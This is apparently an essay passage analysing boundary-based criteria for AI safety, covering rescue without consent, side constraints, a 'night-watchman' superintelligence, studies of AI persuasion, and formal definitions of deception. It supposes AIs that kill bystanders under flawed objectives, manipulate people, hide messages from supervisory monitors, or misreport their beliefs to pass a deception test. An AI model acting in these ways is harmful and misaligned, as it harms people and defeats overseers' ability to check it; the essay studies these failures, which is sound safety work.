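Doctors and lawyers have several substitutes for the consent of someone who cannot give it. One is implied consent, which is inferred from conduct. A man who rolls up his sleeve when the nurse picks up a syringe has agreed to the injection without saying so. To rely on implied consent, an AI needs to know what the person did and what it means where they live, and it can learn both by watching people. But the cyclist has done nothing that indicates whether they would agree to surgery. If riding on a public road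 counted as implied consent to emergency treatment, people could refuse only by staying off public roads.

Presumed consent is a policy of treating people as willing unless they have indicated otherwise, as some countries do with organ donation. The AI has to know roughly what share of people would agree and look for signs of refusal, such as a card in the cyclist's wallet. Hypothetical consent depends on what the cyclist herself would say if she could answer, so the AI needs a model of her religion, her fears and how she would feel about living with a disability.

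Suppose that 98 out of 100 unconscious accident victims would want an operation, and that one of the other two carries a card refusing it. Under presumed consent, the AI operates on everyone except the card carrier and wrongs one person. Under hypothetical consent, it might spare that person too, but only by finding out a great deal about all 100. Keeping such files on everyone in case they have an accident seems at odds with respecting boundaries, and the AI would again be inferring preferences. Approval after the event is no better as a test, even though most patients are glad that a surgeon saved them, because an AI operating on someone's brain could make them approve of anything.

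Another way to justify rescue requires less knowledge. An AI could cross a boundary without consent if the person will otherwise lose the ability to decide, the crossing is likely to preserve that ability, and a search turns up no refusal. When a surgeon found a second tumour in a sleeping patient, waiting seemed the right default because the patient could decide once she woke up. The cyclist, however, will never be able to decide unless someone operates. This rule fits Critch's view of a living system as something that keeps its own decision-making going, and applying it mostly requires medical knowledge. An AI following it would still wrong a patient who objects but never wrote the objection down. The rule also wouldn't cover an operation to save an unconscious man's hand, since losing the hand wouldn't take away his ability to decide.

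Dalrymple's test for piercing might allow the cyclist's operation without any appeal to consent. Cutting into her makes the model of her as a bounded person less accurate for a few hours. But she would die without the operation, and a dead body doesn't keep the outside world out, so over the following years the model is probably much more accurate if the AI operates. The result therefore depends on how long a period the AI counts. If it counts decades, the test would also allow an operation on a patient who was awake and had refused.

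Small children are a harder case. Suppose a four-year-old with a dirty cut needs a tetanus injection, but she is screaming and pulling her arm away. Her conduct implies refusal, and it also contradicts any presumption that she agrees. Asking what she would say if she were competent to decide is hardly asking about her, because a competent four-year-old would be a different person. A refusal often counts even from an adult who lacks capacity, but few people apply that principle to a small child who refuses an injection.

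Parents normally decide whether a child gets a tetanus injection. An AI would have to know who the parents are and when to override them, since courts in many countries will order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds. The courts appeal to the child's interests, so an AI that copied them would need some account of what is good for children. The rule about preserving the ability to decide provides a minimal account, because a child who dies of tetanus never grows up to make her own decisions. The rule would allow the injection and the transfusion, and leave ear-piercing to the parents.

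A flat ban on crossing boundaries without consent could also lead an AI to oppose human reproduction. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro (2024) considers how a powerful AI might act if it followed deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions. Some of these theories forbid imposing serious harm on anyone without their consent. Every life contains serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born, so some philosophers conclude that having children is wrong. D'Alessandro worries that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could accept this argument and persuade humanity to go extinct.

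### Killing Hitler in 1940

Roman Leventov raised the problem of protecting other people in an exchange with Lakin on LessWrong. He thinks boundaries matter and researchers could formalise them, but he doubts that any simple rule of conduct follows from them. People intrude on one another all the time, he says, and sometimes it would be highly unethical not to. One of his examples is killing Hitler in 1940, which he thinks most of the people and countries with a stake in it would have judged ethical.

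Lakin replied that the theory might have to minimise net boundary violations, so that one killing could be acceptable if it prevented many. He disliked this answer because it comes very close to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome. He wondered whether there was another way to deal with the case but did not propose one.

Nozick had already described two ways to treat rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The first is to aim for as few rights violations as possible, whoever commits them, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone with this aim would punish an innocent man to calm an angry mob if the mob would otherwise do something worse. The second is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what the agent itself may do. An AI under side constraints would choose the action that best achieves its goal among those that violate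 nobody's boundary. It would not punish the innocent man, even if nothing else would calm the mob.

Side constraints can look irrational because someone who thinks violations are terrible should want fewer of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a man who must not kill one innocent person, even if doing so is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. Obeying the rule against killing then leaves three people dead instead of one, a problem philosophers call the paradox of deontology.

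Nozick answers that people are separate. A person may accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. But when someone kills a bystander to save three strangers, the bystander gets nothing in return, and no larger being called "society" benefits. The Stanford entry adds that the paradox assumes that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that this badness adds up across people. Nozick rejects both assumptions. The entry also criticizes him, fairly, for never explaining why rights should always outweigh well-being. In a footnote, Nozick raises the possibility of breaking a constraint to avoid "catastrophic moral horror" but says he hopes largely to avoid the question.

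A criterion meant to prevent human extinction can't easily avoid the question of whether an AI may cross a boundary to prevent a catastrophe. D'Alessandro reports that many deontologists now accept a threshold, so that killing one person to save five is wrong but killing one to save a million may not be. But if an AI has such a threshold, anyone who wants it to kill can try to convince it that a catastrophe is coming. The AI's makers would also have to trust its moral rules, the training that instilled them, and its application of them in each case. D'Alessandro thinks near-certainty about all of this is implausible in the near term. An absolute constraint seems safer for the first very powerful systems, though it would let people die whenever the AI was right that killing one person would save many more.

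An AI with an absolute constraint still needs a way to rank its options when all of them break the constraint. If it has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it should choose the thousand deaths, as D'Alessandro says, but a bare list of prohibitions doesn't rank the two outcomes. An AI that can safely do nothing will rarely face such a choice, but one flying a damaged airliner over a city might.

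Programmers can't create a side constraint by attaching a heavy penalty to each violation that the AI itself commits. Suppose the AI scores plans by G − λN, where G is progress towards its goal, N is the number of violations it will ever commit, and λ is a large number. An army is about to seize the AI and use it to kill ten people, and the AI can prevent this by killing the general. Killing him makes N 1 instead of 10, so the larger λ is, the more strongly the AI favours doing it. In D'Alessandro's larger-scale version, an AI that thinks it wrong to create people, and expects its makers to use it to settle the galaxy, might kill all 10¹⁰ or so humans now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more later. A side constraint has to rule out the violation the AI is considering now, even when committing it would keep the AI from doing worse later.

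Dalrymple has made proposals of both kinds. If designers apply his test for piercing to each person separately, it works as a side constraint, and killing a bystander fails the test no matter how many other people it saves. But in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he endorsed a plan to protect boundaries. That sounds like a goal, and an AI with that goal has a reason to cross one boundary to protect others.

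### What an attacker gives up

However, a side constraint doesn't have to protect attackers, so Lakin could have agreed with Leventov about Hitler without aiming to minimise violations. Nozick's ban on aggression doesn't rule out defensive force against someone who is a threat, even an innocent one, such as a man someone else has thrown down a well who will crush you when he lands.

Nozick also suggests a ceiling on defensive force. Let H be the harm that the attacker threatens and r his degree of responsibility for it, from 0 to 1. The defender may inflict up to

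f(H) + r × H

where f(H) grows with H and is never smaller than H. The second term is an advance on the punishment that the attacker deserves, and whatever part of it the defender uses comes off the punishment later. If H is 10 and f(H) is simply H, the ceiling is 10 against a man in the grip of a psychosis and 20 against one who knows exactly what he is doing. Below the ceiling, the defender may use only as much force as it takes to repel the attack. If it would take more than the ceiling allows, the defender has to retreat.

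Hitler was fully responsible and the harm was enormous, so the ceiling would allow killing him. It is harder to show that killing him was necessary, because Göring was next in line and might have carried on the war. An AI might also struggle to identify Hitler as the attacker. His orders reached his generals through their eyes and ears, and the people who physically pierced anyone's boundary were mostly soldiers, policemen and camp guards. To trace the killing back to him, an AI would need a theory of responsibility, which it can't get from the concepts of infiltration and piercing. Nozick also doesn't settle what a defender may do to innocent people in the way, such as prisoners strapped to the front of an army's tanks. He says only that a theory centred on non-aggression must eventually answer this question.

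Dalrymple may not want an exception for attackers. In February 2023 he wrote that a world with new and alien AI minds would need a guardian able to threaten force, but that perhaps all it should do is defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Taken literally, this would have let the guardian destroy Hitler's tanks but not kill or imprison him. Imprisonment would violate his boundary because a model that predicts how a free person behaves would fail for a prisoner, just as it would for someone whose house was surrounded by concrete.

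### The night watchman

Dalrymple had described such a guardian in August 2022. He wanted a "night watchman" for the time after the acute danger from AI had passed. This AI would be too powerful for anyone to overthrow, and its only job would be to guarantee every citizen a baseline of security. Dalrymple has said that his phrase descends from Nozick's "night-watchman state", which only protects people against things like force, theft and fraud.

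He also gave the AI an objective. Each citizen i has a score bᵢ for how far anyone has violated their boundary, and a score rᵢ for how far they fall short of basic access to natural resources. Both are zero when all is well and negative otherwise. On the natural reading of his description, the AI tries to raise the lowest score that anyone has:

U = min over all citizens i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

An AI that adds up the scores might let one person die to spare a million people a slap. Using the minimum score avoids this, because no number of slaps can then outweigh a death.

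Suppose a world has three people, Ann, Ben and Cat, who all have enough resources. One broken leg scores −4, two broken legs −6 and death −10. A gang is about to break both of Ann's legs, but offers to let her go if the AI breaks one of Ben's legs and one of Cat's. Later, a murderer attacks Ann and the AI can't save her.

| What happens | Ann | Ben | Cat | Lowest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
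| The gang breaks both of Ann's legs | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| The AI breaks one of Ben's legs and one of Cat's | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| The murderer kills Ann, and the AI protects the others | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| The murderer kills all three | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |

Under the formula, the AI accepts the gang's offer because −4 is better than −6. Lakin's rule of minimising net violations would forbid this, since the total gets worse, and so would a side constraint. An AI following the formula would therefore be more willing to hurt bystanders than one following the view that Lakin found too utilitarian.

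The murder case is worse because once Ann is doomed, the lowest score is −10 whatever happens to Ben and Cat, so the AI has no reason to protect them. The world has several hundred thousand murders a year, and the AI would have to prevent all of them to improve its score.

The standard fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on, which economists call leximin. The AI then protects Ben and Cat. But suppose the only way to save them from the murderer is to kill Ann, who in this version is a bystander in no danger. The original formula ranks the two options equally, because someone ends up at −10 either way. Leximin ranks (−10, 0, 0) above (−10, −10, 0), so the AI kills Ann, which is what side constraints are meant to prevent.

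The resource score also allows violence. If Cat is short of water, with a score of −5, and Ben is guarding the only well, the AI may break Ben's leg to reach it. In Nozick's minimal state, the government may not force some citizens to help others, so Dalrymple's watchman does considerably more than Nozick's.

Dalrymple wrote the formula in a tweet, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished specification. The obvious correction is to keep a similar goal, use leximin to break the ties, and add a side constraint on how the AI pursues the goal. The AI would then refuse the gang's offer and protect Ben and Cat from the murderer, unless the only way to protect them was to kill Ann. It would still need a rule about how much force it may use on the gang and the murderer.

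Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) makes a very similar proposal, though Neyman learned only afterwards that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had been thinking along the same lines in 2022. He assumes that researchers know how to build AI they can trust, but that countries are racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) and might go to war over it. A leading country or coalition, or ideally the United States and China by treaty, would build a superintelligence to keep the peace.

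Neyman's watchman would prevent invasions, genocide, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences outside its control. It would leave one-off murders to ordinary police, so a single murder would not set the score for the whole planet. Neyman expects that the watchman would hardly ever have to hurt anyone. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn it that the invasion would fail. If Russia invaded anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring people. Nozick requires a defender to use no more force than necessary, so a defender that can disarm an army cannot justify killing the soldiers. A more capable AI would therefore have fewer cases in which it could claim that crossing someone's boundary was necessary.

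Deciding who the aggressor is would still be hard. A commenter on Neyman's post asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a state began killing an ethnic minority and the minority tried to secede. Neyman includes genocide among the things to prevent, but stopping one inside a country would require the watchman to cross a national border, which Critch also counts as a boundary. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* offers a reason to put people before borders. Nozick points out that nations contain individuals whom outsiders may legitimately defend, whereas an individual does not contain other individuals.

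Taiwan is a harder case for the theory. Neyman thinks the great powers might insist on exceptions before they agreed to the watchman, and that one exception might let China invade Taiwan. He would regret that exception but might accept it. Critch wanted boundaries to be in place before any bargaining began, but here the great powers would be bargaining over whose boundaries the watchman protects.

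### Crossing first and paying afterwards

Nozick also examined a more permissive rule, under which anyone may cross another person's boundary if they fully compensate that person afterwards. Full compensation leaves the person no worse off, in their own view, than if the crossing had never happened. Under this rule, an AI with no time to ask for consent could break a neighbour's fence to get a child out of a burning house, then pay for the fence.

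One of his objections to making this the general rule is that it divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a film company would pay up to £1,000 to use a garden for a day, and the owner would accept anything over £200. If they negotiated, they would settle on a price in between. If the company may use the garden without consent and compensate the owner afterwards, it pays £200 and keeps the whole £800 gain.

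Nozick's main objection to allowing every crossing that is compensated is that some of them would make people afraid. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it was worth it. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will spend the month afraid. The attacker can compensate his victim for the broken arm, and perhaps for the dread, but nobody compensates all the people who were frightened and never attacked. Keeping the attacks secret wouldn't help, because people who knew that the system allowed them would still be afraid and could no longer work out the odds. Other crossings don't cause this fear, such as when a stranger may take someone's car next month and will pay for all the inconvenience. Nozick would prohibit the crossings that people fear even when they are sure of compensation.

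Nozick doesn't want to prohibit every other crossing without consent. Sometimes nobody can reach the person in time, or reaching them would be prohibitively expensive. He imagines someone spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, and someone who can be consulted only after brain surgery. If the act doesn't spread fear and does a great deal of good, compensating the person later may be enough. He admits he has no precise principle for how much good is enough, and says a society would need some mechanism to decide.

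The unconscious cyclist fits these conditions well. Nobody can ask her, few people live in fear of emergency surgeons, and the operation itself roughly compensates her because she would otherwise be dead. Whether it does depends on the baseline for compensation, a question that Nozick raises and sets aside. If someone's condition was already getting worse, compensation could be measured against their condition at the time or against what would have happened to them otherwise. A surgeon who removes the cyclist's spleen to save her leaves her worse off in one respect by the first baseline, but decades better off by the second. The second baseline makes more sense for rescue, but it is dangerous elsewhere, because an AI that took the organs of a man who was going to die tomorrow would owe him compensation for only one day of life.

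The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also points out that if a right only entitles people to compensation for losses, they have no right against interference that leaves them better off. An AI could then force surgery on a competent adult who had refused it, as long as the surgery did her good. Nozick opposed that kind of paternalism, and later in the book he treats a right as control over what happens, which payment alone cannot override. A rule for AI rescue would therefore have to let a competent adult's refusal block the surgery, whatever the benefit.

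Cross-and-compensate is almost no help when the injury is death. The victim can't receive the payment and so can't be compensated, which means the rule again requires prior consent. The argument from fear also supports requiring consent, since few policies would frighten people more than one that let an AI kill them and pay their families. In discussing risky activities, Nozick mentions that people could sell in advance the right to any payment due on their death. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and a payment of $10 million, that right would be worth at most $1,000, which the seller could spend while alive. That might be tolerable for railways and mines, where nobody knows who will die. But when an AI decides to kill a particular person, the victim is known in advance, and the AI would have to offer that person enough, while they were alive, to make up for certain death.

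## Can influence that arrives through the senses be a violation?

A widow is thinking of putting her £40,000 savings into an investment fund that is almost certainly a fraud. Suppose a retired teacher writes her a page explaining how such frauds work, and she keeps her money after reading it and thinking it over. Now suppose a swindler instead writes her a page of the same length praising the fund. She again thinks it over, but this time she invests and loses her savings. Neither writer touches her, and both pages reach her through her eyes.

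Lakin suggests in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that people whose mental boundaries hold are not manipulated. A short proof shows that this is false if Critch's infiltration is the measure of whether a boundary holds.

### A teacher and a swindler

Infiltration at one time step, I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P), is what knowing the outside world adds to a prediction of the widow's next inner state and actions. Suppose that everything that affects her comes through her senses. Her next state is then some function of her present state and chance:

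(V′, A′) = f(V, A, P, N)

Here N is random noise, such as the chance firing of neurons, and it is independent of V, A, P and E taken together.

Once the present values are fixed at V = v, A = a and P = p, (V′, A′) depends only on N. Since N is independent of all four variables, an observer who already knows v, a and p learns nothing about N from E, and therefore nothing about (V′, A′). This holds for every choice of v, a and p, so the infiltration at that step is zero. If it is zero at every step, it stays zero however Critch combines the steps.

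The proof doesn't depend on where P came from. The swindler might have built a detailed psychological model of the widow and tested a thousand drafts on it. All that work is part of E and reaches her only through the page, which the observer already knows about. Checking for exfiltration doesn't expose him either if he learned her weaknesses by listening to her, because speech is one of her normal ways of affecting the world.

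Suppose each writer picks one of 1,024 equally likely pages, so the choice takes 10 bits to specify. Nothing about the widow gives a clue to the choice, and she remembers whatever she reads. For comparison, imagine an implant that writes the same page directly into her memory.

| Content | Infiltration if she reads it | Infiltration if an implant writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's warning | 0 bits | 10 bits |
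| The swindler's pitch | 0 bits | 10 bits |

Replacing the teacher with the swindler changes neither column. By this measure, an implant that taught her something true and useful would be worse than the letter that ruined her.

Critch has the beginnings of a reply. He has written that people choose their actions using simplified models of the world, and that an AI that ruins the accuracy of those models takes away their ability to choose actions for the effects they want. He calls this a kind of boundary violation. He was thinking mainly of AI systems that make the world behave in unexpected ways, but the idea extends naturally to deception. After she reads the pitch, the widow's model of the world wrongly has the fund paying her money back with interest. That error seems the right place to look for what the swindler did to her. But infiltration doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require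 comparing her beliefs with the facts, as would a formal test of informed consent.

Influence on preferences is even harder to judge than influence on beliefs. Critch points out that there are rules for how beliefs ought to change, such as Bayes' theorem, but he knows of no comparable rules for preferences. He describes letting someone else change your preferences as a profound kind of vulnerability and a way of opening a boundary. Yet people pick up wants and moral judgements from one another all the time, in a fairly uncontrolled way, and he thinks this helps them cooperate. A rule against influencing anyone's preferences would therefore forbid a good deal of friendship and education.

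### Speech, noise and advertising

In his answers to the commenter on Lakin's post, Dalrymple says he sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. In his view, a noise that injures someone pierces the boundary, unlike ordinary speech, because it changes them in a way that doesn't make sense as a change in their mental state. A stimulus can also pierce the boundary by falling outside the "operating conditions" of the senses, as he suggests certain superstimuli do. Superstimuli are artificial stimuli that provoke a natural response more strongly than the real thing does. The standard example is a giant plaster egg that a bird abandons its own eggs to sit on.

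The commenter also asked about an AI that offers a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advert, knowing that they will now accept it. Dalrymple answers that this is definitely not a violation, because the AI is exploiting tendencies that it did not corrupt. If the AI itself shows them the advert, his answer is "maybe". He says that an advert is not a violation if it affects decisions in the way that typical human interactions do, but that an unprecedented superstimulus is a violation. He adds that the kinds of advertising that have precedent are already pretty bad, and he calls this a weak point of the concept.

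It is too weak to count the swindler's fraud as a violation. Investment fraud is very old, and a model of how people typically behave should predict that some of them fall for it. Suppose a second swindler buys the widow's name from the first and sells her worthless shares. He is only exploiting a tendency that somebody else created, so he falls under Dalrymple's "definitely not".

The verdict on superstimuli holds only if Dalrymple's bounded model of a person stays fitted to how people responded in the past. If researchers refit it after every new stimulus, the proof above applies again. A model with extra routes into the person then predicts no better, so even a hypnotic video that arrives through the eyes does not pierce the boundary. With a fixed model, whether AI persuasion counts as a violation depends on how far people's responses to it depart from those past responses.

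### How unusual is AI persuasion?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Across four experiments, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

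The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table gives, in percentage points, each group's effect relative to the control group and the AI's lead over that group.

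| Persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

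When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Would Dalrymple's test register any of this? Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Take a bounded model that expects 34%, because it comes from experience with the most effective human group. A freer model can include an arrow that runs directly from the fact that the persuader is an AI to the participant's decision, and it predicts 48%. The bounded model's extra error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

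0.48 log₂(0.48/0.34) + 0.52 log₂(0.52/0.66) ≈ 0.06 bits per conversation.

If the bounded model is based on the least effective human group and predicts 24%, the AI's violation is about 0.20 bits and that of the most effective humans is about 0.04. A carefully placed threshold could separate them. But the size of the AI's violation more than triples depending on which humans the designers treat as typical, and even 0.20 bits is small compared with the 1 bit from a device that writes the result of a single coin toss into someone's head.

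A better model of the participants shrinks the violation further. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while even the coached debaters made only about five. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. Once they controlled for it, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Participants perceive these claims, so a bounded model may use them. A model that does will predict the AI's success quite well, which leaves little or no piercing.

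The designers could look at the input instead, and say that 37 claims in 14 minutes is outside the operating conditions for human conversation, as it is outside the range of the study's human persuaders. But a newspaper puts thousands of words in front of a reader at once, so volume alone can't be the violation. A limit on volume would also be easy to meet. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). In each conversation, such an AI would be within the normal range for a very good human debater. But no debater of that quality has ever conversed with every voter in the country on the same evening, and a test that examines one person at a time wouldn't detect an AI doing so.

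Covert persuasion can have much less effect than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

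This result is reassuring about elections, at least for one policy and a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity, but it is awkward for Dalrymple's test. Most people would say the chatbot with a secret agenda wronged its users more than the one that argued openly, yet the open conversation had about ten times the effect. A test based on unusually large effects would therefore flag the more honest chatbot.

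Some people doubt that the large effects carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that frontier models out-persuade the best humans in studies but finds no evidence that they do so outside them. That affects how urgent the problem is, but the boundary criterion is meant to hold for systems well beyond today's, and it has to specify which kinds of influence they may use even if most people are hard to persuade.

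### What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation in one of three ways. According to one account, a manipulator bypasses the victim's reason, as a subliminal image is supposed to do. Infiltration instead measures influence that bypasses the senses. Critch could perhaps move the boundary inwards, so that conscious reasoning became the channel through which the rest of the mind perceives things. A subliminal image would then count as infiltration. But someone would have to work out which brain processes count as reasoning, and the swindler's influence still wouldn't count as infiltration, because he gives the widow reasons and she reasons from them.

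The trickery account fits him much better. A manipulator, on this account, leads the victim into a mistake, usually a false belief. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws roughly the same line in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them instead. But people can also make mistakes about how much something matters. A company selling burglar alarms might use only true stories about burglaries and leave its customers far too frightened. To call their fear a mistake, an AI needs some view of how frightened they should be, so it must again judge people's values.

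Other cases involve no mistake. A man who sulks until his wife agrees to move house may hide nothing from her, and she may be right about how he will behave if she refuses. Philosophers who explain manipulation as pressure have such cases in mind. But pressure comes in degrees, and nearly every negotiation involves some.

D'Alessandro doubts that these accounts will be enough for superhuman AI. On a common view, manipulation works by deception, pressure or both. He replies that a superhumanly persuasive AI could presumably convince people without deceiving them, and that pressure takes many forms, with no clear way to tell which are wrong. So he thinks it is hard in general to draw a principled line between manipulation and rational persuasion backed by great rhetorical skill, psychological insight and knowledge of the audience.

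He says the line is hard to draw, which is weaker than saying there isn't one. The swindler is on the wrong side of any sensible line, and a criterion that caught only such clear cases would still be worth having. But the experiments suggest that people can't be relied on to notice even these. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

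The persuader's instructions may make little difference either. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) compared an AI told to persuade people with one that had no such instruction but could still supply relevant facts and counterarguments. The second AI reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the reduction from the first. Only an AI that had to argue without evidence did clearly worse. A good lesson and a deliberate attempt at persuasion can therefore look the same from the outside and work equally well. A test that distinguishes teaching from deception has to consider what is true and what the speaker believes.

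### Forbidding the AI to speak

Dalrymple suggested two ways to cover psychological harm, and said he would like to see more work and proposals. The simpler is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans. Supervisory AIs of about human ability, running in an isolated environment, would examine every action the systems proposed and reject any they could interpret as a message with significant meaning.

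This would stop an AI swindler completely without anyone having to define manipulation, but it would also stop the teacher. An AI doctor could not ask a patient for consent or explain the risks of an operation. The peacekeeping AI that Neyman proposed would have to destroy an invading army's weapons without first warning the army to turn back. Humans could speak for the AI, but if they relayed what it had written, it would still be communicating with people.

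The rule also causes problems whether the supervisors apply it strictly or loosely. Almost anything people can observe may mean something to them, including a drone that hovers over a crowd or a power station that shuts down an hour after a hostile speech. The AI can do very little in public if the supervisors reject all such actions, but if they reject only obvious messages, a much cleverer system may find messages they don't recognise. A superstimulus might have no meaning at all, so the designers would still need the piercing test for that.

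A commenter on Lakin's post replied that a ban was probably not a realistic option, because countries and companies were already using such systems as weapons in economic warfare. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, which makes a ban look even less likely. A ban makes more sense for a few exceptionally powerful systems, such as the one that searches for plans in Dalrymple's original scheme, which doesn't need to converse with people.

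Weaker rules would have smaller downsides. Limiting an AI to human length and speed removed its lead over the best debaters, but it was still as persuasive as they were. Another option is disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they know it is trying to persuade them. Its experiment covered 60 British policy positions, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. The more effective form of disclosure reduced persuasion on every one, by an estimated 2 points or more. Disclosure strengthens people's own defences without requiring anyone to judge the content of the argument. But it presumably also makes people more suspicious of honest arguments, and it depends on whoever runs the chatbot being willing to disclose.

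### Surprised by the truth

Dalrymple's other suggestion was the blogger Mariven's criterion for deception. *A Criteron for Deception* (Mariven, 2026) set it out in full about two years after he mentioned it. Under this criterion, Alice deceives Bob with a statement if she expects it to make him more surprised to learn what she believes is the truth.

The surprise at an outcome to which someone gave probability q is −log₂ q, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half and grows as the outcome seems less likely. Write ω for the true state of the world, q(ω) for the probability that Bob gives it now, and q(ω | s) for the probability he gives it after hearing the statement s. Alice deceives him if

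E[ −log₂ q(ω | s) ] > E[ −log₂ q(ω) ]

where E here means the average according to Alice's own beliefs about the world and about Bob.

In the widow's case, this criterion separates the two pages even though they have the same infiltration. Suppose both writers are 95% sure that the fund is a fraud, and she starts at 50%, so each writer expects the truth to surprise her by 1 bit. The swindler expects his page to bring her down to 10%. This raises her expected surprise to 0.95 × 3.32 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 3.16 bits, so he is deceiving her. The teacher expects his page to bring her up to 90%. This lowers her expected surprise to 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 3.32, or about 0.31 bits, so he is not deceiving her.

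Another advantage of the criterion is that it covers deception by true statements. The swindler's page may say only true things about the fund's handsome offices, but it is still deceptive if he expects it to mislead its reader. The criterion also doesn't require proof that he meant to deceive. Mariven intends it for any system that models the world, models what other people believe about the world, and uses those models to choose what to tell them. It can therefore apply to an AI that chooses its words purely for their effect on people and never considers whether they are true.

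In an earlier formulation, Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to move his beliefs further from her own. Mariven notices that by this definition, a patient who honestly describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist is deceiving the cardiologist. The patient, who knows no cardiology, expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient thinks unlikely. Under the version based on surprise, this isn't deception, because the patient expects the cardiologist to end up closer to the truth.

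Dalrymple acknowledged a drawback of the criterion. An AI applying it has to model human mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says is certainly not completely accurate as science. The people checking the AI also need to know what it believes, since an AI that misreported its beliefs could make any statement look honest. They would therefore need to know what both the human and the AI believe, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

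A misleading message can also pass the criterion if it includes enough unrelated truths. Unless someone narrows the subject, ω is the state of the entire world, and surprise about unrelated questions adds up. The swindler's pitch raises the widow's expected surprise by 2.16 bits. Suppose he adds a paragraph that correctly answers three yes-or-no questions about local history. If she had no idea of the answers before and now believes him completely, the paragraph lowers her expected surprise by 3 bits. The whole page then lowers it by 0.84 bits and passes. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation would have plenty of room for such padding. The obvious remedy is to apply the criterion separately to each question that matters to her, but somebody would then have to decide which questions those are, and the answer depends on her preferences.

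The criterion also judges only what a speaker says. An AI that knew about the fraud and kept quiet would pass.

Other recent definitions of deception differ on whether behaviour is enough to define it. Thormann (2026) argues that it is not, because skilled deception may look exactly like honesty. He proposes a definition based on generalised versions of belief and desire, which an AI could have even if it lacks the human kinds. Applying this definition depends on how well we can find such states inside a model. Thormann contrasts it with two behavioural definitions from 2025. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive on some question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under nearly ideal conditions. Dung says that an entity can deceive if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs, and does so because those beliefs serve its goals.

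The choice of definition matters when a speaker is sincerely wrong. If the teacher had honestly believed the fund was sound when he recommended it, his advice would be deceptive under Tarsney's definition but not under Dung's or Mariven's. Tarsney's version has some appeal for AI safety, since people can lose their savings to a mistaken AI as easily as to a dishonest one. But applying it requires working out what the widow would believe under those ideal conditions.

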